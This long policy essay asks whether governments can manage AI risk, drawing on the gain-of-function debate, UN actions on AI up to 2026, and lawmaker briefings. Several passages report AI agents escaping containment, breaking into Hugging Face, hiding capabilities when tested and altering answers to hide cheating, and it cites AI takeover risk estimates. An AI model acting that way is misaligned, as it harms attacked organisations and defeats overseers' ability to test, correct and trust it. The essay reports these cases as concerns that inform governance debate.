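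There is no international ban on gain-of-function research. The Biological Weapons Convention permits peaceful research, which is how virologists describe their experiments. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement that includes promises on laboratory safety but does not ban any kind of experiment. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part. The American government does want other countries to follow its example, and in July 2026 its health department, HHS, encouraged "international partners to join us" in ending the research, which counts as a statement on the scale of five levels of action.

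Other countries probably have further to go. Before the ban, Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told the Senate that American oversight of pathogen research was arguably the most rigorous in the world (Wolinetz, 2024). The number of laboratories able to handle the deadliest pathogens has grown from at least 13 in 1999 to at least 53, in 22 countries. The molecular biologist Alina Chan gave these figures in a *New York Times* essay that called for a regulator independent of both researchers and their funders. They are taken here from *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in The Defender, which is run by a group that campaigns against vaccines. Not all of these laboratories do gain-of-function research, but a ban on American funding would not stop the ones that other governments pay for.

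Soares had acknowledged that experts on biological risk might name better targets than gain-of-function research. One candidate is the sale of synthetic DNA, which a buyer might use to assemble a pathogen. In another national measure, the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in late 2026, and biosecurity experts praised them with reservations, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

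### Whether the American ban weakens Soares's claim

Part of what Soares wrote in 2022 is out of date. He complained that the government kept funding research that made things worse, but the American government has since ended or suspended funding for the work it considers most dangerous. A reader had asked him whether restrictions within the next year would change his view of how much a warning shot could help. The restrictions took about two and a half years.

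Another commenter, who worked on improving institutions, had said that activists normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform and expect many failures along the way. The ban came six years after the pandemic began, so by that standard Soares declared the practice run a failure too early.

The way the ban came about also bears on Soares's doubts about advisers. Bhattacharya was an outside critic of American pandemic policy in 2020, and by 2025 he was running the NIH. That fits the hope Soares was sceptical of, that governments change course once people who want the change hold senior posts. But Bhattacharya arrived with a new president, after the origin of COVID-19 had become a partisan question, rather than rising slowly through the ranks of expert advisers as the hopeful effective altruists had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares suspected in 2025 that politicisation had made the problem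 harder to solve. In the United States, it may have supplied the will to act while making the ban less secure, since a later president who disagrees can withdraw the policy.

Soares's claim that the world was nowhere near a global ban still holds, and it is the claim that matters most for global institutions. Yudkowsky and Soares conceded in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, but they saw little or no global coordination. Wentworth's question was about governments acting jointly, so one government's decision about its own grants does not answer it. The delay also counts against the optimists if AI moves faster than virology, since ChatGPT was released almost three years after the pandemic began.

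The events therefore show that governments can learn something from disasters, which the strongest version of the pessimists' claim denies. But they are consistent with a weaker version, that governments learn slowly, separately and in ways that depend on who wins elections. Even the weaker version is discouraging for anyone hoping for a binding international limit on AI.

### What one failure can prove

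Many replies to Soares accept that governments handled the pandemic badly but deny that this shows much about how they would handle AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, said the only viable counterargument he had heard was that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another, even when the first is objectively harder. On this view, COVID-19 is a single data point, and there is still some hope, perhaps a 10 percent chance, that governments will act sensibly on AI. He wanted someone to look for the best examples of governments solving problems that resemble AI.

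One commenter on Soares's post thought that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because states have much stronger reasons to want a bomb. If so, governments have already succeeded at a harder task than the one they failed at. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and could pressure allies that relied on them for protection. Kaj Sotala recalled a rule of thumb from the researcher Anders Sandberg, that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons turned out to be of little use in modern warfare, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Sandberg's rule explains those successes but gives no reason for optimism about AI, which a great many people want.

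On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Soares had ignored threats that governments handled well, sometimes before any harm occurred. Governments and companies fixed the Y2K date bug before it could do much damage. American astronomers, on instructions from Congress, have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids big enough to cause a global catastrophe. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons left over from the Soviet Union. The reader suggested that the response to a threat depends on factors such as whether it could affect decision-makers personally, whether a remedy is available, whether the harm has a clear date, and who is advising. Y2K had a date that everyone knew and a remedy that programmers understood, but there might be neither for an AI system that slips out of control.

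A defender of Soares answered that these successes set the bar too low. Soares thinks AI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved, so matching their best past performance would not be enough. Optimists would need signs that outside advocates can get at least one government to do better than any government has before. The defender saw COVID-19 as one of the few chances to test that, and thought the result fell short even of ordinary success. The defender still saw some point in trying to improve governments, as long as the plan for AI didn't depend on it.

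It is unclear how hard anyone had tried to get a ban. Soares wrote of a "valiant effort", but one reader complained that nobody in the discussion had named a campaign or even a policy paper. Another doubted that effective altruists had put much work into banning gain-of-function research at all, and a third vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity experts had seen easier ways to reduce the risk. If few people pushed for a ban, its absence is weak evidence that governments cannot be persuaded. But a commenter called Vaniver argued that if such an obvious policy was not worth pursuing, then perhaps policy work cannot deliver the much larger wins that AI would require.

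A participant based in Britain came away from the pandemic with the opposite impression to Soares's. Influencing policy had seemed easy and effective to them, and they were disappointed that so few people were doing it. This is one person's experience, and being heard on some pandemic measures is a much smaller achievement than securing an international ban. But the account is first-hand, and it suggests that Soares may have generalised from American politics.

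Some governments may not have seen COVID-19 as a warning about laboratory research. Fabian Schimpf, another commenter, observed that many officials believed the virus had passed to people from animals, so banning laboratory experiments was not the obvious lesson. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which protects people from viruses of any origin. He added that if officials could not infer the danger of a real laboratory leak from a possible one, they would find it much harder to infer the danger of superintelligence from the misbehaviour of today's AI.

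Virologists' own interests may explain part of the delay. A contributor to a related forum discussion suggested that governments rely on experts with careers and reputations at stake to judge the safety of their own work. Chan's proposal for an independent regulator responds to the same problem. Governments depend at least as much on AI companies to explain what their systems can do, and these companies have far more money at stake than any virologist.

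Greater competence might not help. One commenter recalled that when physicists warned Western governments that an atomic bomb was possible, the governments listened and hurried to build one. Another had argued that the US government takes AI more seriously than it took COVID-19 because it sees AI as a national security issue. That is a reason to expect the government to act, but it might act by racing China.

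### Putting numbers on the disagreement

A calculation with invented numbers shows how people can draw very different conclusions from the same failure. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that governments are capable of handling AI. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, governments would then be capable in 300 and incapable in 700. If incapable governments fail to ban gain-of-function research 95 percent of the time, they fail in 665 of those 700 worlds.

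Now suppose that even capable governments would fail to ban it 60 percent of the time, because competence varies so much from issue to issue. Capable governments then account for 180 of 845 failures, so someone who learns of the failure should lower the chance that governments can handle AI from 30 percent to about 21 percent. People who call COVID-19 a single data point are reasoning roughly this way.

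If capable governments would fail only 10 percent of the time, they add just 30 failures, bringing the total to 695. The chance then drops from 30 percent to about 4 percent. Soares's argument requires something like this second assumption. He thinks any government able to manage AI would almost certainly have managed something so much easier.

The same calculation can include the American ban. If, after the earlier failure, capable governments were twice as likely as incapable ones to impose such a ban, the 21 percent rises to about 35 percent and the 4 percent to about 8 percent. Someone who attributes the ban to party politics would think it nearly as likely from either kind of government and would hardly change either figure.

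The history of gain-of-function research gives some support to the 60 percent assumption. The United States paused funding in 2014, resumed it in 2017, kept it going through a pandemic and stopped it in 2025, though the danger was much the same throughout. When a government's response to the same danger varies this much within eleven years, its performance at any given moment is a poor guide to how it will handle another danger later.

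But a person can reject Soares's inference and remain about as pessimistic as he is. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky's contrast with nuclear weapons might put the initial chance at 5 percent rather than 30, because AI brings growing wealth and there is no clear sign of where to stop. On the gentler assumption, the failure to ban gain-of-function research lowers that chance only from 5 percent to about 3 percent. Nearly all of this person's pessimism comes from beliefs about AI, so better pandemic policy would do little to change it.

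## What the United Nations has done about AI risk since 2023

Governments never negotiated a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, so we can learn little from the pandemic about what they do once a danger is on the UN's agenda. Since AI joined that agenda in July 2023, states have held four high-level Security Council meetings about it and created a panel of scientists and a yearly conference, but they have not agreed on any binding limits. The table sorts the main steps into the five levels of action.

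| Date | Step | Level | Loss of control or extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Security Council holds its first formal meeting on AI | Statement | One invited scientist warns of extinction |
| March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI | Statement | Neither |
| September 2024 | The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI reports | Advisory body | Loss of control, as one risk among many |
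| September 2024 | States adopt the Global Digital Compact | Statement | Neither |
| December 2024, September 2025 | The Council meets on AI twice more | Statement | "Existential" threats in 2025, mostly from military misuse |
| August 2025 | The Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Advisory body | Neither |
| February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the panel's members | Advisory body | Does not apply |
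| July 2026 | The panel publishes its preliminary report | Advisory body | Loss of control and "catastrophic outcomes" |
| July 2026 | The Dialogue meets for the first time | Statement | The panel's findings are on the agenda |
| September 2026 | The Council hears from AI company heads | Statement | Loss of control and a risk to all humanity |
| November 2026 | States extend the talks on autonomous weapons | Statement | Human control of weapons only |

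### From a first meeting to a scientific panel

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that they could not trust a handful of companies to guarantee the safety of systems nobody yet understood (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). He asked governments to help develop tests of what the systems could do and how they might fail. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned of human extinction.

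The governments spoke mostly about other things. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. An informal Council meeting in December 2023 dealt with hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists the second formal meeting on 19 December 2024, chaired by the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken.

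The United States wrote the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It had more than 120 co-sponsors and passed without a vote in March 2024. China followed in July with a resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution imposed any obligations, and both left out military uses.

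Secretary-General Guterres asked about forty experts to work out what the UN should do. Their report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but not an agency with inspectors. The experts thought states might need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They did not specify how serious or concentrated the risks would have to be, so governments can endorse the idea indefinitely without acting on it.

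States took up the two modest recommendations within days in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology attached to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Pact mentions catastrophic and existential risks in general terms. The Compact's passages on AI cover risk and human oversight, but not extinction or loss of control.

The General Assembly took another eleven months to act on the promise. On 26 August 2025, Guterres welcomed its decision to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*, 2025). The Assembly reached consensus by limiting what the two bodies can do. The panel may assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and both bodies must keep to civilian AI. A government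 that regards its most capable models as military assets can therefore argue that they fall outside the panel's mandate.

The consensus had broken by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the appointments went ahead. Because members serve in a personal capacity, two Americans joined the panel despite their government's opposition. Two Chinese scientists also joined.

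### What the panel told governments

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ten months after the Assembly created it, and the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. Much of the preliminary report concerns jobs, languages, children and disinformation, but it also treats loss of control as a present problem for policy. The panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as developers give more freedom to AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own. It judged that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that current tests may fail if a model can tell it is being tested and hides what it can do.

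They added that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage may lead to "catastrophic outcomes". The executive summary does not mention extinction. In the UN's announcement, however, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted "our species" among the things at risk.

The report is valuable as evidence partly because of who signed it. The members include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, who said they broadly agreed with the findings, though nobody had to endorse every point. Governments that distrust warnings from AI companies, or from one another, now have a warning written by people they helped to choose. At the launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to UN News.

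However, the panel described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they decide but may get it only after the time for a decision has passed. A study the panel cited illustrates the problem. It found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, the tasks became between eight and nearly forty times longer in the 21 months between the advisory body's recommendation of a panel and the panel's first report.

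The panel can move faster now that it exists. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the panel published a brief on AI agents in September, which described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. That is quick for a UN body, although describing an incident doesn't oblige anyone to act.

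The members also came close to making recommendations, which their mandate forbids. They wrote that coordinated international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and countries. They called for rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting so that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". They noted that the United States holds 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. A majority in the Assembly can appoint a panel, but the countries in that majority hold very little of the hardware that a limit would have to cover.

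Governments met to discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. An opening speaker welcomed thousands of participants, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Costa Rica proposed a list of work to finish before the next session, including shared terms, comparable classes of risk, compatible incident reports and a path towards recognising one another's tests and audits (United Nations transcript). If states did this, they would reach the third level, a shared procedure. The panel's next annual report is meant to inform the next session, due in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN* summary.

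### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

The Council had held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025, but its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, had to justify bringing this to a body responsible for peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI puts expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry within reach of more people. That argument is about misuse, which fits the Council's usual work more easily than loss of control does, because a loss of control may involve no offender to sanction.

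Bengio spoke for the panel and was the bluntest of the four speakers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio said AI agents had escaped containment that summer, launched coordinated attacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also called for governments to license the most advanced AI.

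He mostly criticized the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." If the race is a set of choices by a few firms, a handful of governments could change those choices with ordinary law, but if it is a contest between states, those governments would first need an agreement with their rivals. Bengio himself thought both were involved. He admitted that trust among nations was fragile and still urged them to agree on binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

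Amodei named misuse of AI models and loss of control over them as dangers serious enough for the Council. He said either could make AI "a risk to humanity as a whole". He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe, but said the problem was bigger than one company. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he made three proposals: "narrow" agreements that every state can support, such as the ban on AI-made biological weapons; evaluation systems that keep pace with AI; and common standards for testing models.

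*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he also wanted an international way to report serious incidents. His request for testing closely resembles the one his colleague Clark had made to the Council three years earlier. The proposed ban on using AI to make pathogens would be the easiest to agree on, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons themselves. But it would not address the second of his two dangers, a model that its builders can no longer correct.

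Altman spoke in more general terms, saying that AI could bring a new renaissance or a new industrial revolution of "upheaval and disarray". He said the industry must not let the large apparent benefits lead it to accept too much risk, and told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. According to Arab News, he recalled that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology and thought they should do so again.

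Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was the victim of the July attack, disagreed with this tone. He objected to "fear-based narratives" and to descriptions of AI that borrow from science fiction or treat the software as a person. He saw the biggest risk as unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders or between a few countries and everyone else. The Indian Express reported him as saying that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. He proposed open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents.

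Delangue and Amodei both wanted companies to disclose incidents, and states could agree on that without settling who is right about extinction. Limits would be harder for states to agree on. The panel had warned in July that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, so wide release makes any later limit harder to enforce. But restricting release leaves power with the few firms and countries that Delangue worries about. Each executive's advice also suited his company, since Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to closed ones.

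The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. He wanted states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Britain supported a single set of global standards. Lewis Brown of Liberia warned against letting "today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe", according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*.

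According to Shang and Tan, Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must stay in control of AI but said that each state should decide on the controls for itself, and that dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus. Coverage of the meeting focused on the United States and China, but Russia also has a veto. It could block a binding Security Council decision even if the United States changed its position.

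French policy also contained a tension. The day before, President Macron had told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models for themselves. But he also said that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France meant to take part, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

### What the United States and China say they want

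President Trump told the same Assembly that the United States rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said the country would encourage AI rather than restrain it, and would watch it closely through the Department of Justice. The United States had taken this position before the French meeting. A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

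Kratsios gave his reasons in 2026, saying that a government's first duty was to ensure that AI benefits its own citizens and protects their liberty, dpa-AFX reported. He also said that fast progress was no reason to pause development. According to The Indian Express, he argued that the Council should help countries develop their own expertise because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand".

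Guterres draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," he said in July, and he offered the panel as the remedy. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, though it would have had reason to welcome a body that only collects evidence if its main objection were a lack of understanding. It may think that its own experts understand AI better than a UN panel can. But the vote suggests that the administration objects to the UN having any role, and more evidence from the panel would not meet that objection.

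The United States opposed the panel in 2026, but in 2024, under another president, it had led the General Assembly's work on AI. An election changed its position, as happened with American policy on gain-of-function research, and a later election could change it again. This is some reason for optimism, although an agreement that depends on who is president would be fragile.

China presents itself as a supporter of the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI was "a shared asset for all humanity" and must not become a game for rich countries. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said technology companies should submit to the law and to public oversight. He also attacked "certain major Powers", which dpa-AFX took to mean the United States, for using monopoly to keep their lead. He invited other countries to join China's own initiative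 on global AI governance.

China would give up little by meeting these demands. More open-source AI and fewer technology blocs would help Chinese developers, who release many open models and face American export controls. Nothing in the reported speech would limit what Chinese companies may build. Still, China wants the UN to have a role, and the United States does not. President Xi said in Washington the next day that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control. Their direct talks on AI incidents take place outside the UN.

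### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's longest negotiation on AI, which concerns autonomous weapons, gives a rough idea of how fast the UN moves. States first met to discuss these weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a convention that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. They set up a formal group of government experts, which began work in 2017 and produced eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons.

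In 2023 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, which India and Russia opposed. The UN expert group in Geneva was then asked to draft the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. At the Security Council's 2025 debate on AI, Secretary-General António Guterres went further and renewed his call for a binding treaty by the same deadline, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. At the review conference in November 2026, states instead extended the talks to 2028.

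Armies adopted AI without waiting for the UN to act. Borenstein and Peltz reported that in August 2026 a Russian drone apparently chose a target using AI and killed three Ukrainians. In the same week as the Council briefing, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the General Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN. The Geneva talks proceed by consensus, so any participant can block a result, and armed forces want the weapons. States have worked faster elsewhere. When talks under the same convention failed to ban landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and they signed it in December 1997, fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. The willing states got a strong treaty quickly because they went ahead without the powers most likely to object. That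 approach works less well for AI, which the United States and China dominate.

### How each side reads the record

Optimists are struck by how fast attention has grown. In 2026, 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Guterres now calls runaway AI one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. He has proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight, and by November he was urging governments to open talks on one. When states created the panel and the Dialogue, Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds public uses of AI, called them "scaffolding" for stronger institutions (Dhar, in *The U.N.'s AI Turning Point*).

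The count of speeches shows that governments give AI more priority than they did before, but not that they are readier to accept a limit on it. The earlier debate took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few people outside the field thought much about AI, and many of the 128 speakers were concerned with access or accountability rather than catastrophe.

Pessimists point out that after three years of attention, states have gone no further than an advisory body, and the country with most of the world's AI computing power voted against appointing it. Three international AI summits outside the UN had yielded only non-binding pledges by September 2025, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. Commenting on the Council's 2025 debate, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, complained that technologies now change faster than diplomats can reach consensus. Daniel Forti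 of the International Crisis Group was slightly more positive, telling Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not driving the global discussion but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

The UN's work on AI is not slow by the UN's own standards. On climate, UN bodies founded a scientific panel in 1988, states signed a framework convention in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed binding limits on rich countries' emissions, which the United States never ratified. An AI process that began in August 2025 and kept to that timetable would produce a convention in 2029 and limits in 2034. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s could find this record fairly encouraging, but someone who expects it before 2030 would need states to move several times faster than they did on climate, and the United States to take part.

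## Whether evidence and argument change officials' minds

Governments may be slow to act on AI because officials do not believe it could cause an existential catastrophe, or because they believe it could but still lack enough reason to act. Better evidence or more conversations would help mainly in the first case.

### Have officials heard the argument?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, mostly blames officials' inaction on a lack of awareness. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He thinks few have weighed the arguments and rejected them. He concludes that people worried about AI should put more effort into talking to officials and less into research. His think tank does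 this outreach itself, so he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

Segerie thinks governments could already do a lot with what they know, for example by requiring independent tests and incident reports. To show what political will might achieve, he cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world tries no harder to prevent it than it does now, and about 19 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement. He had earlier put the risk under such an agreement at 7 percent, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

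The essay sorts policymakers into four levels of engagement and estimates how many members of the US Congress have reached them.

| Level | Where the policymaker stands | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people see a big problem | 40 at Level 0 or 1, judging by public remarks on AGI or loss of control |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI poses an existential risk | Included in the 40 |
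| 2 | Actively pushes for safety | No count given |
| 3 | Pushes for safety even at some cost or alone | Roughly 3 |

Level 1 is belief and Level 2 is close to priority. Level 3 resembles commitment, although a legislator who takes a political risk does not commit the state.

Segerie writes that the 40 members are up from a handful in early 2023 and that the number doubles about every five and a half months, but these figures are inconsistent. Growth from five members to 40 by mid-2026 would be three doublings in about 40 months, or one every thirteen months. Even growth from a single member would mean doubling every seven or eight months, so the five-and-a-half-month rate can describe only part of the period. A slightly later count of 39 included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, so interest in the subject has not yet split along party lines.

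The commenter Mass_Driver proposed an eight-step ladder that separates private from public concern, and Segerie agreed that it was better. The distinction affects the count in Congress, because a count based on public remarks omits members who worry privately and includes members who mention AGI without fearing it.

CeSIA also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A commenter objected that people can describe a danger without using those words, and used an AI model to search by meaning instead. That search found concerns about loss of control in 108 submissions, or 7 percent. Segerie then reviewed a similar group of submissions with an AI model's help and found about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

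However, some officials who never mention extinction may already believe it is possible. In another of Segerie's examples, about ten civil society organisations that privately took catastrophic risk seriously sent a joint text to an international consultation without naming a single risk, because they feared officials would stop reading if they did. Officials have similar reasons to keep quiet about extinction.

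### Why belief might not be what is missing

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks many policymakers have heard about AGI and chosen to dismiss it. After the AI summit in Delhi, he reported that talking about very powerful AI in global policy circles seemed impolite because people saw "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Segerie replies that Ball still changed some minds in Delhi with a report in hand. He argues that if officials distrust the messenger, they need to hear from advocates independent of American companies.

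A professional policy advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying raised a different objection in the comments. The advocate argued that American policymakers seek money and votes, so changing their beliefs will be very difficult if neither donors nor the public want the same thing. Another reader said that officials would have to engage with the problem if voters pressed them.

Segerie thinks the link between voters and policy is weak. Polls have long shown that most Americans support regulating AI, but the federal government has largely not acted on it. He finds that the biggest advances often came from one legislator who cared a lot, such as Scott Wiener in California or Alex Bores in New York, both of whom sponsored state laws on AI safety. But even a convinced legislator needs the approval of people with other incentives, and California's governor vetoed Wiener's first AI safety bill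 in 2024.

A commenter with experience on the edges of Washington politics doubted that advocates should begin with loss of control. The commenter could not name anyone who had won over a political operator by arguing that superintelligence might escape human control, but had convinced one that terrorists might use AI to make a virus. The commenter hoped that officials who wrote laws against misuse would cover the other dangers too. Governments treated Anthropic's Mythos model mainly as a cyberweapon, which gives some reason to doubt that they would.

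### What happened when campaigners briefed British lawmakers

ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, did the opposite of what this commenter advised and asked British lawmakers to sign a statement whose first sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". The statement also says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Early on, staffers and members of Parliament (MPs) who saw it predicted nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

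Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by mid-May 2025, and that one in three of those the campaign met had publicly supported it. She thought that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Her later essay, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to lawmakers in person, and the campaign had over 100 supporters.

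*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) gives later figures. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. If all 160 meetings were first meetings with such politicians, about 78 signed after a meeting and about 47 signed some other way. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in late July.

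These results support Segerie's claim that many politicians have never heard the argument and will respond to it when they do. But ControlAI supplied most of the figures, and lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with it. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting were also self-selected. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) says the campaign began by writing to every British lawmaker. There are more than 1,700 of them, counting the devolved legislatures, so fewer than one in ten took a meeting. Those who did were probably already more curious or more worried about AI, and a briefing might persuade far fewer than half of the rest.

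Selection could also explain part of the rise from one in three to about one in two. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to secure, and support grew faster once she had 40 to 50, because lawmakers introduced her to colleagues and felt safer joining people they trusted. People tend to introduce colleagues they expect to be receptive. Her team also had more practice by then, and AI had improved. Nobody compared briefed lawmakers with similar lawmakers who were not briefed, so the effect of each cause cannot be determined from the figures.

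ControlAI's campaign still did well by the standards of British advocacy, with only about three staff working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year, but it started with 61 percent public support and a sympathetic press. ControlAI began with few such advantages. It also met ministers far less often than its opponents did. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

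Support in Parliament has led to debates and proposed laws, but not yet to action by the government. Members of the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction, and 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. It would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

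More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, and the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government also rejected a "kill switch" for AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Yet the foreign secretary endorsed the AI executives' warnings at the Security Council that same month, so disbelief alone is unlikely to explain the refusal.

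Convinced politicians may also draw conclusions that the campaigners would not. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would include formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Both aims are reasonable, but building up a national AI industry gives more people a stake in opposing limits.

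It is also unclear how much of the recent activity came from lobbying. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British bill and a similar American one to growing fears that AI systems would escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face was also still recent. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, gives much of the credit to Jacob Coxon, saying that lawmakers woke up when Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. ControlAI had already explained the danger to many British politicians, so the events and the briefings may have reinforced each other.

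### Experiments on other subjects

Researchers have run controlled studies of how officials respond to evidence, though none of these studies concerned extinction from AI. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings.

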